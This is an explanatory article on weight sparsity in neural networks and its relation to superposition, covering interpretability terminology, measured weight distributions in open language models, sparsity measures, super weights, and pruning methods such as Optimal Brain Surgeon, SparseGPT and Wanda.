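# Weight sparsity in neural networks and its relation to superposition

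## Weights, activations, features and superposition

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Its output for a given input depends on its weights, the trained numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Weight sparsity is the share of those weights that are exactly zero; in a 99% sparse network, 1 weight in 100 is nonzero. Ordinary training produces dense networks, in which hardly any weights are exactly zero and nearly every unit has at least a slight effect on every unit of the next layer.

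Superposition is the hypothesis that dense networks represent more properties of the input than they have units, with overlapping representations. Weight sparsity and superposition both matter to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. A network with sparse weights has fewer connections to trace, and in a network without superposition it would probably be easier to say what each unit represents. The relationship between the two is harder to explain and requires some terminology.

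### Inside a layer

A layer takes a list of numbers $x$ and returns another list $y$. It multiplies $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a constant $b_i$ (the bias) to each result, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each result separately:

$$y = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ sets how strongly input $j$ pushes output $i$ up (if the weight is positive) or down (if it is negative). If the weight is zero, there is no connection. A common choice for the nonlinearity $\sigma$ is ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Without a nonlinearity, any stack of layers would reduce to a single matrix multiplication.

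Each output $y_i$ is a neuron, and its value on a particular input is its activation. Weights are fixed after training, while activations change with the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates that a nonlinearity acts on separately. Rotating these coordinates would change what the layer computes, which encourages features to align with them but doesn't guarantee it.

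Modern language models are mostly transformers, and part of a transformer has no neurons in this strict sense. A transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is the layer above followed by a second matrix. Neither block hands its output straight to the next. Each adds it to a shared vector, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer changes the stream $h$ like this:

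$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original word vector and everything that earlier blocks have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream's coordinates are arbitrary, because rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Many neurons also share the stream's dimensions. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

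### Features, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a wheel here". The usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and is present with strength $f_i$, the activation vector is the sum

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

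and a later layer can read off a feature by taking the dot product of $h$ with a suitable direction. That is convenient, because a dot product is what each row of a weight matrix computes anyway. The familiar illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

The assumption does not hold everywhere. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples and treats the assumption as a useful approximation. By its definition, a feature must do more than correlate with a concept, because changing the feature should also change the behaviour that goes with the concept. There is no settled definition beyond that. Elhage and colleagues (2022) considered three and leaned towards calling a feature any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they conceded that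 this is slightly circular. Their definition also depends on an imagined larger network, which matters when comparing a real network with that larger one.

Weights connect features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects cars from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The window and wheel detectors, the car detector and the weights between them form a circuit, a set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour. In transformers, researchers define circuits at several levels of detail, and a unit may be a feature, a neuron, an attention head or a whole MLP.

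Researchers test whether part of a network contributes by ablating it, which means replacing its value with zero or its average and seeing what changes. If a neuron's value is normally near 5, setting it to zero removes its information but also gives the rest of the network an input it rarely receives, so the resulting damage combines both effects. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studies transformers trained with almost all weights at zero, ablates a node by fixing it at its average activation over the training text. Researchers can also ablate a single connection, or weight. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* scores a weight by how much removing it changes the loss on average, where loss is the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce. The loss rises if the weight was helping and falls if it was making predictions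 worse.

### Three kinds of sparsity

The word "sparse" has at least three meanings in this literature. Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are zero, and one can measure it without running the network. A related measure is the L0 norm, the number of nonzero entries, which for a 99% sparse matrix is one hundredth of the total. Activation sparsity is the share of neurons whose output is zero on a given input. Feature sparsity is how rarely a feature is present in the data. A feature present in 2% of inputs has density 0.02. Most of the features people have in mind are rare in this sense. For example, very few words in a body of text refer to Martin Luther King.

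Activation sparsity depends heavily on the nonlinearity. For a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that 94.8% of activations are exactly zero with ReLU and 0.0002% with SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that equals zero at only one input value. Networks that use the square of ReLU are about as sparse as the ReLU model. *BitSparse* (2026) reports an average sparsity of 92.73% in the MLPs of Nemotron-H, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, with little variation between batches of text. In a much smaller model from the same paper, sparsity was about 50% at the start of training, roughly as expected if random weights make a neuron's input negative as often as positive, and rose quickly to 82%.

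Most current language models do not use ReLU, however. Llama 3 and Qwen3, among others, have a gated MLP, for which *Prox* (2026) gives the formula

$$(xW_{\mathrm{up}} \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\mathrm{gate}}))\,W_{\mathrm{down}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Such models have many activations close to zero and few at zero, as *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes, so a figure for their activation sparsity depends on how small an activation has to be before one ignores it.

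The three kinds of sparsity are sometimes linked. For example, some of the zero activations in the 1.5-billion-parameter ReLU model come from dead neurons, whose incoming weights have all shrunk to almost nothing. In general, though, a network can have one kind without the others, and it is easy to construct examples.

A mixture-of-experts model divides a layer into many sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each input. The neurons in the other experts do nothing on that input, but their weights are still nonzero and may be used on the next one. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) uses a separate term for this, "network sparsity", based on the ratio of active experts to all experts.

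Pruning, which means deleting weights from a network while trying to preserve its performance, can produce sparse weights with dense activations. For example, if a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, deleting all but ten of each neuron's incoming weights makes the layer's weights 99% sparse. Each neuron still receives ten inputs, and if those are as often negative as positive, a ReLU neuron without a bias will be active about half the time. A SiLU neuron will be active almost all the time.

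Sparse features can produce dense activations. Suppose a 100-dimensional activation vector represents 500 features, each present in 1% of inputs, so that a typical input contains about five. If each feature's direction has a nonzero component along all 100 axes, as is normal when nothing favors particular axes, the sum of the five will almost surely have no zero entries.

A result about how one kind of sparsity affects superposition does not carry over to another kind without further evidence. Chaudhari and colleagues compared small dense networks with small mixtures of experts that had the same total number of parameters. Models with more experts packed fewer features into each dimension, even though none of their weights had been set to zero. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) accordingly treats research on sparse weights as separate from research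 on sparse activations.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one concept, but many are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated ones. A well-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues generated images that excite this neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained recognisable whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, which suggests that the neuron responds to cats and cars separately rather than to some subtle property they share. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and its value doesn't show which of them matter.

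Superposition is the leading explanation. The term, in this sense, comes from the same study of InceptionV1, where the pure car detector feeds into a layer that has no such neuron and instead spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Elhage and colleagues stated the hypothesis in 2022 that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, reading one feature also picks up a little of every other feature present. Feature sparsity keeps this interference low. In the smallest case, one number stores two features as $f_1 - f_2$, where a positive value signals the first and a negative value the second. This fails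 only when both are present and cancel. If each has density 0.02 and they occur independently, both are present on one input in 2,500, whereas using the number for one feature alone would miss the other on one input in 50. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show with a simple example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Suppose two features lie along the axes of two neurons, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere with each other. The paper therefore defines superposition without reference to neurons. Its definition requires that the feature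 directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover every feature to a stated accuracy. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds two other causes of polysemantic neurons: nonlinear representations of features, and compositional representations that do not consist of features at all.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real language model comes from superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The evidence for it in these models is decent but indirect. Methods that look for directions instead of neurons have reportedly found up to 34 million interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, while the residual stream of even a large model has at most tens of thousands of dimensions. But these methods can also find interpretable features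 where there is no superposition. Demonstrations of superposition in small artificial networks are much firmer because the experimenters choose the features.

The distinction matters for sparse weights because a later layer needs two weights to read one feature in the rotated example, but only one when the features lie on the neuron axes. Training for few nonzero weights would therefore favour aligning features with neurons, even if the number of features per dimension stayed the same. So finding that neurons have become easier to interpret is not enough to show that superposition has gone.

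### Cause, symptom or cure

Elhage and colleagues conjectured from their experiments on small networks that the networks people train in practice are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In the imagined larger network, each feature has its own neuron. Most pairs of features are unrelated, so most of the weights between neurons are zero. The real network represents the same features with fewer neurons, so each weight serves many pairs of features and the sparsity is no longer visible in the weights.

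If that picture is roughly right, zeros in a real network's weights could be related to superposition in three ways. They could cause it, since deleting weights takes away capacity and might push more features onto whatever remains. They could result from it, since weights at or near zero would be traces of connections missing from the larger network, partly hidden by interference. They could also reduce it, which is the hope behind training with few nonzero weights, because spreading a feature over many neurons stops being worthwhile when connections are scarce.

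Early work gives reasons to be careful with that hope. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) reports less interference after dividing a fixed number of nonzero weights among more neurons, which makes it hard to tell whether the zeros or the extra neurons reduced it. Clean neurons also might not be enough in a transformer. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* argues that even with a perfect list of features, those features would have to communicate through a residual stream with too few dimensions, where the effective connections between them would still overlap.

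## How many weights in a trained network are close to zero

Ordinary training produces many small weights and almost no exact zeros. The weights start as random numbers, usually from a normal distribution, and training adds many small updates to them. Nothing in that process drives a weight to exactly zero. Most training runs also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a tiny percentage at each step and so never brings a nonzero weight all the way to zero.

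The number of weights near zero depends on the threshold used. In a normal distribution centred on zero, 8.0% of weights lie within 0.1 standard deviations of zero, 0.8% within 0.01 and 0.08% within 0.001. The curve is almost flat around zero, so a threshold ten times stricter gives a share ten times smaller, and no threshold is more natural than another. But if 99% of a matrix's weights are exactly zero, the share stays at about 99% however small the threshold gets. Lowering the threshold and checking whether the share levels off is therefore a quick test for weights that are exactly zero.

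The threshold for counting a weight as close to zero has to be relative to the typical size of the weights. A fixed cutoff of 0.001 would count 8.0% of normally distributed weights as close to zero if their standard deviation were 0.01, but only 0.8% if it were 0.1.

### Measured distributions

There doesn't seem to be a good published count of exact zeros, or of weights below a stated size, for recent open language models. But researchers have published the shapes of the weight distributions, which are enough to estimate the counts.

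*WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights of Llama-2-7B with the best-fitting normal distribution. It measured the largest gap between the actual and fitted shares of weights below any given value. This gap was under 1 percentage point in every layer for the MLP matrices and for the attention matrices that carry content from one position to another. The share of these weights within 0.1 standard deviations of zero is therefore within 2 points of the 8.0% expected from a normal distribution. Exact zeros can make up at most 2%, because a larger share at a single value would widen the gap, and the true share is probably far lower. The query and key matrices, which determine how much each position attends to each other one, fit less well and had slightly heavier tails. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern.

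A wider survey, *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026), found similar results in 12 open models from seven families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3. It fitted a Weibull curve to the sizes of the weights. The curve's shape parameter is about 1.20 for normally distributed weights and lower when more weights are either very small or very large for their matrix. For MLP weights, the typical value was between 1.186 and 1.204 in all 12 models, even though the scale of the weights differed almost tenfold between families. Query and key weights were further from normal, with typical values of 1.10 to 1.16 in most of the models that store them separately and 0.76 to 0.99 in two OLMo models. In some layers of one OLMo model, query and key weights were as small as about 0.00001.

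All of these models started from normally distributed weights. In the five whose starting weights are public, Ding found that training moved the MLP matrices a long way and left them pointing in very different directions, while the overall shape of the distribution stayed the same. The fit has a serious limitation because it leaves out the smallest 10% of weights in each matrix. In a normal distribution, these lie within about 0.13 standard deviations of zero, and they matter most here. The comparison by Lifar and colleagues is better evidence for counts near zero because it uses the whole distribution.

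Si, Jiang and Shen (2025), in *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, reached the stronger conclusion that the weights of large models truly follow a normal distribution. They measured kurtosis, which reflects how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution, and found averages between 2.83 and 3.33 in nine language, image and multimodal models. But they first removed every weight more than three standard deviations from the mean. Normally distributed weights would have a kurtosis of 2.83 after that trimming, so eight of the nine models had somewhat heavier tails than normal.

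*Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) describes the same kind of weights as heavy-tailed because a few are much too large for the normal curve that most of them follow closely. Ding divided the largest weight in each transformer layer by the size that 99% of the layer's weights stay below. This ratio would be a little over 2 if the weights were normally distributed. In eight models the typical ratio ranged from 6.6 to 27.7, and in one layer of an OLMo model it was 107. These outliers have almost no effect on the number of weights near zero.

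Zeros and near-zeros do occur in particular places. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) examined 291 public model repositories for input word vectors with a length below one millionth. Such vectors occurred in 67 of the 190 models that keep separate tables for input and output words, and in none of the 101 that use one table for both. The paper attributes them to weight decay, which is almost the only thing that changes the input vector of a word piece that rarely occurs in the training text. In Qwen models with at least 3 billion parameters, Ding found a second group of unusually small weights in the early MLP layers. In the layer he inspected closely, much of that group came from whole neurons whose weights had shrunk together.

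Compression can also create exact zeros. Rounding normally distributed weights to the nearest multiple of their standard deviation reduces storage to about two bits per weight and sets 38% of them to zero. A heavily compressed model can therefore contain many zeros that were not there after training.

### Measures of sparsity

Since a thresholded count depends so much on the threshold, several measures try to do without one. For $N$ weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$, write $L_1$ for the sum of their absolute values and $L_2$ for the square root of the sum of their squares. If the total of the squares is fixed, $L_1$ is smallest when a single weight holds all of it and largest when all weights have equal size. The ratio $L_1/L_2$ therefore runs from 1 for a single nonzero weight to $\sqrt{N}$ for equal ones. Hoyer's index rescales the ratio so that 0 means equal sizes and 1 means a single nonzero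 weight:

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{N} - L_1/L_2}{\sqrt{N} - 1}$$

For a large number $N$ of normally distributed weights, $L_1/L_2$ is about $0.80\sqrt{N}$, so Hoyer's index is about 0.20 even though the matrix is dense. A reported index of 0.2 or 0.25 is therefore weak evidence of sparsity.

Kurtosis, for weights that average zero, is

$$\text{Kurtosis} = \frac{N\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}$$

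The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures how unequally a population shares its wealth. To compute it, sort the weights by absolute size from smallest to largest and write $|w|_{(k)}$ for the size of the $k$-th:

$$\text{Gini} = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{|w|_{(k)}}{L_1}\cdot\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}$$

The Gini index of the weights' absolute values is 0 when all weights have the same size and close to 1 when a few of them account for nearly all of the total. For normally distributed weights it is 0.41.

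The measures can give sharply conflicting results. The table gives their values for three matrices of one million weights each: one with normally distributed weights, one with 99% zeros and normally distributed weights elsewhere, and the first matrix with one weight increased to 100 standard deviations.

| Measure | Normal weights | 99% zeros | Normal weights and one outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share within 0.1 standard deviations of zero | 8.0% | 99.0% | 8.0% |
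| $L_1/L_2$ | 798 | 80 | 794 |
| Hoyer's index | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Kurtosis | 3 | 300 | 101 |
| Gini index | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.41 |

Unlike the other measures, kurtosis is very sensitive to outliers. Turning one weight in a million into an outlier raises it to the level of a matrix with 97% zeros. This is a problem in practice because trained networks have roughly similar outliers. In one layer of an OLMo model, Ding measured a kurtosis about 446 above the normal value, which mostly reflects a few huge weights.

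Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, compared 15 measures against six requirements, most of which they illustrated with wealth:

- Taking from a large entry and giving to a small one, without reversing their order, should lower sparsity.
- Multiplying every entry by the same number should not change it.
- Adding the same amount to every entry should lower it.
- Joining the list to an identical copy of itself should not change it.
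- Making one entry enormously large should raise it.
- Adding entries equal to zero should raise it.

Only the Gini index met all six requirements. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) lists a newer measure, the PQ index, that also meets them. Hoyer's index failed only the requirement about identical copies, a failure that is negligible for matrices with millions of entries. Counting zeros failed four requirements, including the first, because shrinking a large weight and enlarging a small one by the same amount usually leaves the number of zeros unchanged. Kurtosis also failed the first requirement.

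These requirements were designed for signals and don't settle which measure suits a neural network. For tracing circuits, the number of connections matters more than how unequal they are, so a count of nonzero weights is hard to improve on when the zeros are exact. Hurley and Rickard object that counting treats a tiny value the same as a large one, which makes it useless for noisy data. This objection applies fully to densely trained networks, so Hoyer's index or the Gini index is the better choice for them.

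None of these measures reflects what the weights do. A functional measure would be the largest share of weights that can be set to zero without raising the loss by more than a chosen amount. The result depends on that amount, the test data, the method of choosing weights and whether the network is retrained afterwards, so a figure without those details means little. It can also be much larger than the share of weights near zero. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which pretrained transformers could lose 30–50% of their weights without retraining. In a normal distribution centred on zero, the smallest 50% of weights by magnitude extend to 0.67 standard deviations from zero, and few people would call all of those near zero.

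### Single weights that matter a great deal

A functional measure must also account for weights that matter far more than their size suggests. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single weight from Llama-7B made the model produce gibberish. The model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, so the loss rose from about 1.7 to 7.1. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead, including some larger than that one, raised perplexity only to 6.08.

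The important weight is in the second matrix of an early MLP. Another part of the MLP produces an unusually large activation, and the weight amplifies it and adds the result to one dimension of the residual stream. The huge value then stays there through all the later layers, whatever the prompt. Deleting the weight shrank this value by 75% and cut average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 70% to 35%. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the value, accuracy recovered to about 50%, so the huge activation accounts for a good part of the effect but not all of it. They found similar weights, which they call super weights, in several other models, with at most six per model.

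Later work confirms the effect in these models but suggests it is less universal. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the weights that the original study had listed in five models, and performance collapsed in all five. In OLMo-1B, deleting two weights raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights in the same type of matrix, and performance barely changed. The largest weights can therefore be dispensable, but those models may still have super weights, because the original study found them by looking for spikes in activations, not by size. Lifar and colleagues also found that zeroing a few rows of abnormally large weights in Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by less than 0.01.

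In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) repeated the search in several mixture-of-experts models. Only Qwen3-MoE lost the ability to write coherent text when he zeroed the candidate weights. He suggests that routing inputs to many experts usually prevents any one weight from becoming indispensable, but did not test this.

Super weights are too few to affect any count of near-zero weights. They matter because they violate the assumption, made by the simplest pruning methods, that a weight's size is a good guide to its importance.

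### Dependence on basis and scale

The same computation can have sparse weights in one set of coordinates and dense weights in another. A layer that copies a vector of 1,000 numbers has the identity as its matrix, with 1,000 ones on the diagonal and 999,000 zeros, so it is 99.9% sparse. Rotating the input coordinates at random, while leaving the output coordinates alone, doesn't change what the layer does, but it turns the matrix into a random rotation matrix. The squares in each row still add up to 1, but they are spread over 1,000 entries, so a typical entry has magnitude about $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$ and hardly any are zero. Hoyer's index falls from 0.97 to 0.20 and the Gini index from 0.999 to 0.41, the same values as for normally distributed weights.

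Transformers allow this kind of one-sided rotation because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, apart from scaling factors that one can fold into neighbouring matrices. Rotating the stream would change nearly every weight in the model. Some compression methods rotate weights to spread outliers over many entries. Lifar and colleagues point out that rotation also makes the weights look more normally distributed, because each new weight is a sum of many old ones with random signs.

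A bell-shaped histogram cannot rule out sparse structure in other coordinates, because a sparse matrix also has a bell-shaped histogram after a random rotation. Even super weights depend partly on the basis. The residual stream of Llama-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so a random rotation would spread the one crucial weight over 4,096 weights, each typically about 1/64 of its size. Deleting any one of them would presumably do far less damage. The importance of a single weight in the actual model suggests that training favours some axes of the stream, even though the architecture does not require it.

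ReLU neurons add a freedom of scale. For any positive number $a$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(ax) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

so one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $a$ and divide its outgoing weights by $a$ without changing what the network computes. With $a = 0.001$, incoming weights of 0.5 become 0.0005 and outgoing weights of 0.5 become 500. By doing this to every neuron in a layer, one could push all of the incoming weights below any fixed threshold. The gated MLPs in Llama 3 and Qwen3 have the same freedom between $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, because the output of $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ doesn't go through the SiLU function.

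This rescaling leaves exact zeros unchanged, along with Hoyer's index and the Gini index when they are computed separately for each neuron's incoming weights. Weight decay discourages extreme scalings. In its simplest form, it penalises the sum of squared weights. Rescaling a neuron makes this sum smallest when its incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares.

Rotations are harder to correct for. One could count the virtual weights between features, which stay the same because the feature directions rotate with the matrices, but this requires knowing the features first.

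## Removing weights after training

A pruning method needs a rule for choosing which weights to delete, and the main rules differ in how they estimate the damage from each deletion. Some methods also adjust the remaining weights to compensate.

### From size to curvature

Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights, either within each layer or across the whole network. It needs no data, but it uses a weight's size to measure its importance, and size depends partly on arbitrary scaling. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked all the weights of a small language model, OPT-125M, by size and deleted the smallest 70%. This removed nearly all the weights from some of the attention matrices, which have smaller-scale weights, and left other matrices fairly dense.

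A better rule would estimate how much the loss rises when a weight goes to zero. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), started from the standard approximation for a small change $\Delta w$ in the weights:

$$\Delta E \approx \sum_i g_i\,\Delta w_i + \tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\Delta w_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\Delta w_i\,\Delta w_j$$

Here $E$ is the loss, $g_i$ is its slope with respect to weight $i$, and the second derivatives $h_{ij}$ form a matrix $H$, the Hessian. The diagonal entry $h_{ii}$ is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends as weight $i$ changes. If training has reached a minimum, the slopes are zero and the first sum disappears. Le Cun and colleagues also dropped the last sum, which describes how deletions interact. Deleting weight $k$ means $\Delta w_k = -w_k$, so its estimated cost, or saliency, is half the curvature times the squared weight:

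$$s_k = \tfrac12 h_{kk} w_k^2$$

By this rule, deleting a large weight raises the loss little if the loss is flat in that weight's direction. The full procedure is to train, delete some weights of low saliency, retrain and repeat. On a network with 2,578 free parameters that read handwritten digits, deleting weights by saliency raised the loss much less than magnitude pruning. After retraining, performance was almost unchanged with about 60% of the parameters gone. Before retraining, the saliencies predicted the loss well until about 30% of the parameters were deleted. Beyond that, the actual loss was higher than predicted, partly because the neglected interactions between weights had become important.

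Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), kept the interactions. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, looks for the change to all the weights that sets weight $q$ to zero and raises the loss as little as possible. The solution gives both a correction for the other weights and a cost:

$$\Delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q, \qquad L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

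where $e_q$ is a list with a one in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. If $H$ is diagonal, $[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ is $1/h_{qq}$ and the cost reduces to Le Cun and colleagues' saliency. If all the curvatures are also equal, it ranks weights by size, so magnitude pruning is a special case too.

Hassibi and Stork found that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they examined. In a nine-weight network trained on XOR (output one if exactly one of two inputs is one), each of the three rules removed a different weight. The network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still solve the problem, but the other two could not, even after retraining.

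The difficulty is the size of $H$, which has one entry for every pair of weights. That is about 6.8 million entries for a model with 2,600 parameters and about $5 \times 10^{19}$ for one with 7 billion.

### SparseGPT and Wanda

Frantar, Singh and Alistarh (2022), in *Optimal Brain Compression*, made the calculation exact and efficient enough for the networks then in common use, though not for models with billions of parameters. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, reached that scale with further approximations. SparseGPT is a one-shot method, meaning that it prunes a trained model without retraining. It treats each layer separately and tries to preserve the layer's output on a small sample of text:

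$$\min_{M,\,\widehat W}\ \lVert WX - (M \odot \widehat W)X \rVert^2$$

Here $X$ holds the layer's inputs on the sample, $M$ is a mask of zeros and ones that marks the weights that are kept, and $\widehat W$ holds their corrected values. This error is quadratic in the weights, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas are exact for a single deletion. The Hessian is $XX^\top$ up to a constant factor, with one row and column per input. It is the same for every neuron in the layer because they all receive the same inputs.

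Once different neurons have lost different weights, however, each would need its own inverse matrix. SparseGPT avoids this by going through the inputs in a fixed order and correcting only the weights on inputs it has not yet reached, so all the neurons can share one sequence of inverse matrices. SparseGPT chooses which weights to remove for 128 inputs at a time, so that later choices can take earlier corrections into account. Frantar and Alistarh pruned a 175-billion-parameter model this way in about four hours on one GPU, using 128 text segments of 2,048 tokens each.

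Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a much simpler rule, Wanda. Its score for the weight from input $j$ to neuron $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$, the norm of the input, is the square root of the sum of its squared values over the sample. Wanda compares scores only among the weights entering the same neuron, deletes the lowest, and leaves the rest unchanged. Dropping the off-diagonal entries of $XX^\top$, and a small constant that SparseGPT adds for numerical stability, turns SparseGPT's score into the square of Wanda's.

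Unlike magnitude pruning, Wanda removes the same weights however one rescales the units. Multiplying an input by 1,000 and dividing its weights by 1,000 leaves every score unchanged, and rescaling all of a neuron's incoming weights leaves the order of their scores unchanged. Wanda also tends to keep weights on very large activations. Sun and colleagues designed it to do so because a few activations in large language models are about 100 times larger than is typical.

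### An example where the rules disagree

Suppose a neuron has four inputs, A to D, and we want to delete one of its incoming weights. A and B are uncorrelated with each other and with the other inputs. C and D are near-duplicates, with a correlation of 0.9 (strictly, this is the dot product of their values, which each have norm 1). The last two columns show the squared error in the neuron's output after deleting each weight, first with the other weights unchanged and then with them adjusted to minimize the error.

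| Input | Weight | Input norm | Wanda score | Error, no correction | Error, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 20 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Magnitude pruning deletes the weight of 0.1 on input A, which is the worst possible choice. Wanda deletes the weight of 0.5 on input B, which does a sixteenth as much damage. Optimal Brain Damage, when applied to this output error, also deletes the weight on B. Optimal Brain Surgeon and SparseGPT delete the weight of 0.6 on input C and raise the weight on D from 0.8 to 1.34, because D carries nearly the same information as C.

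However, deleting the weights on both C and D would give an error of 1.86. Each weight can be deleted only if the other remains, so a list of individually dispensable weights is a poor guide to how many can be deleted together.

### How much current models can lose

In an early experiment, Frantar and Alistarh deleted half the weights of OPT-175B, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 8.35 to 8.21. Magnitude pruning at the same sparsity raised it to about 43,000. Pruning harmed smaller models more. When Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights with Wanda, average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 60.0% to 54.2% in LLaMA-7B, but only from 67.1% to 67.0% in LLaMA-2-70B.

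One-shot methods have not got far past that level. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) reports that magnitude pruning and activation-based rules degrade rapidly beyond 60% sparsity on LLaMA-2-13B, while SparseGPT does somewhat better because it corrects the remaining weights. Pruning some layers more than others also helps. In *Building a Nested LADDER for LLM Unstructured Post-Training Pruning*, Cuadrado Ávila, Gollini Navarrete and colleagues (2026) repeatedly pruned a little more from whichever layer could lose weights with the least harm to the whole model. This was no better than existing methods at low sparsity but clearly better from 70% upward.

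Continued training makes a much bigger difference. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, deleted weights in 32 stages and trained a small set of adjustments between stages. Jang and colleagues also pruned gradually but trained all the surviving weights. Their pruning rule is the 1989 saliency with the curvature replaced by a running average of squared gradients, which the training algorithm already keeps. The table shows LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is 5.47 before pruning. The one-shot figures come from Randrianantenaina and colleagues, and those for SparseGPT with retraining come from Jang and colleagues.

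| Method | Training tokens | 70% sparse | 90% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | none | 77 | 6,477 | 124,000 |
| SparseGPT | none | 28 | 1,369 | 15,100 |
| SparseGPT, then retraining | 524 million | 7.7 | 13.4 | 35.5 |
| Gradual, small set of adjustments | 67 million | 11.0 | 21.0 | 46.1 |
| Gradual, all surviving weights | 524 million | 7.5 | 11.6 | 19.7 |

If the remaining weights are retrained, the choice of pruning rule hardly matters at 70% sparsity. Jang and colleagues found that magnitude pruning at that level raised perplexity to about 44,000, but retraining lowered it to 7.72, about the same as for SparseGPT. The rule and the gradual schedule matter much more at 99% sparsity, where magnitude pruning with retraining only brought perplexity down to 50.4.

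At high sparsity, larger models have less of an advantage over smaller ones than the early results suggested. At 90% sparsity, Randrianantenaina and colleagues' method multiplied the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B by 3.8 and that of LLaMA-2-70B by 3.5.

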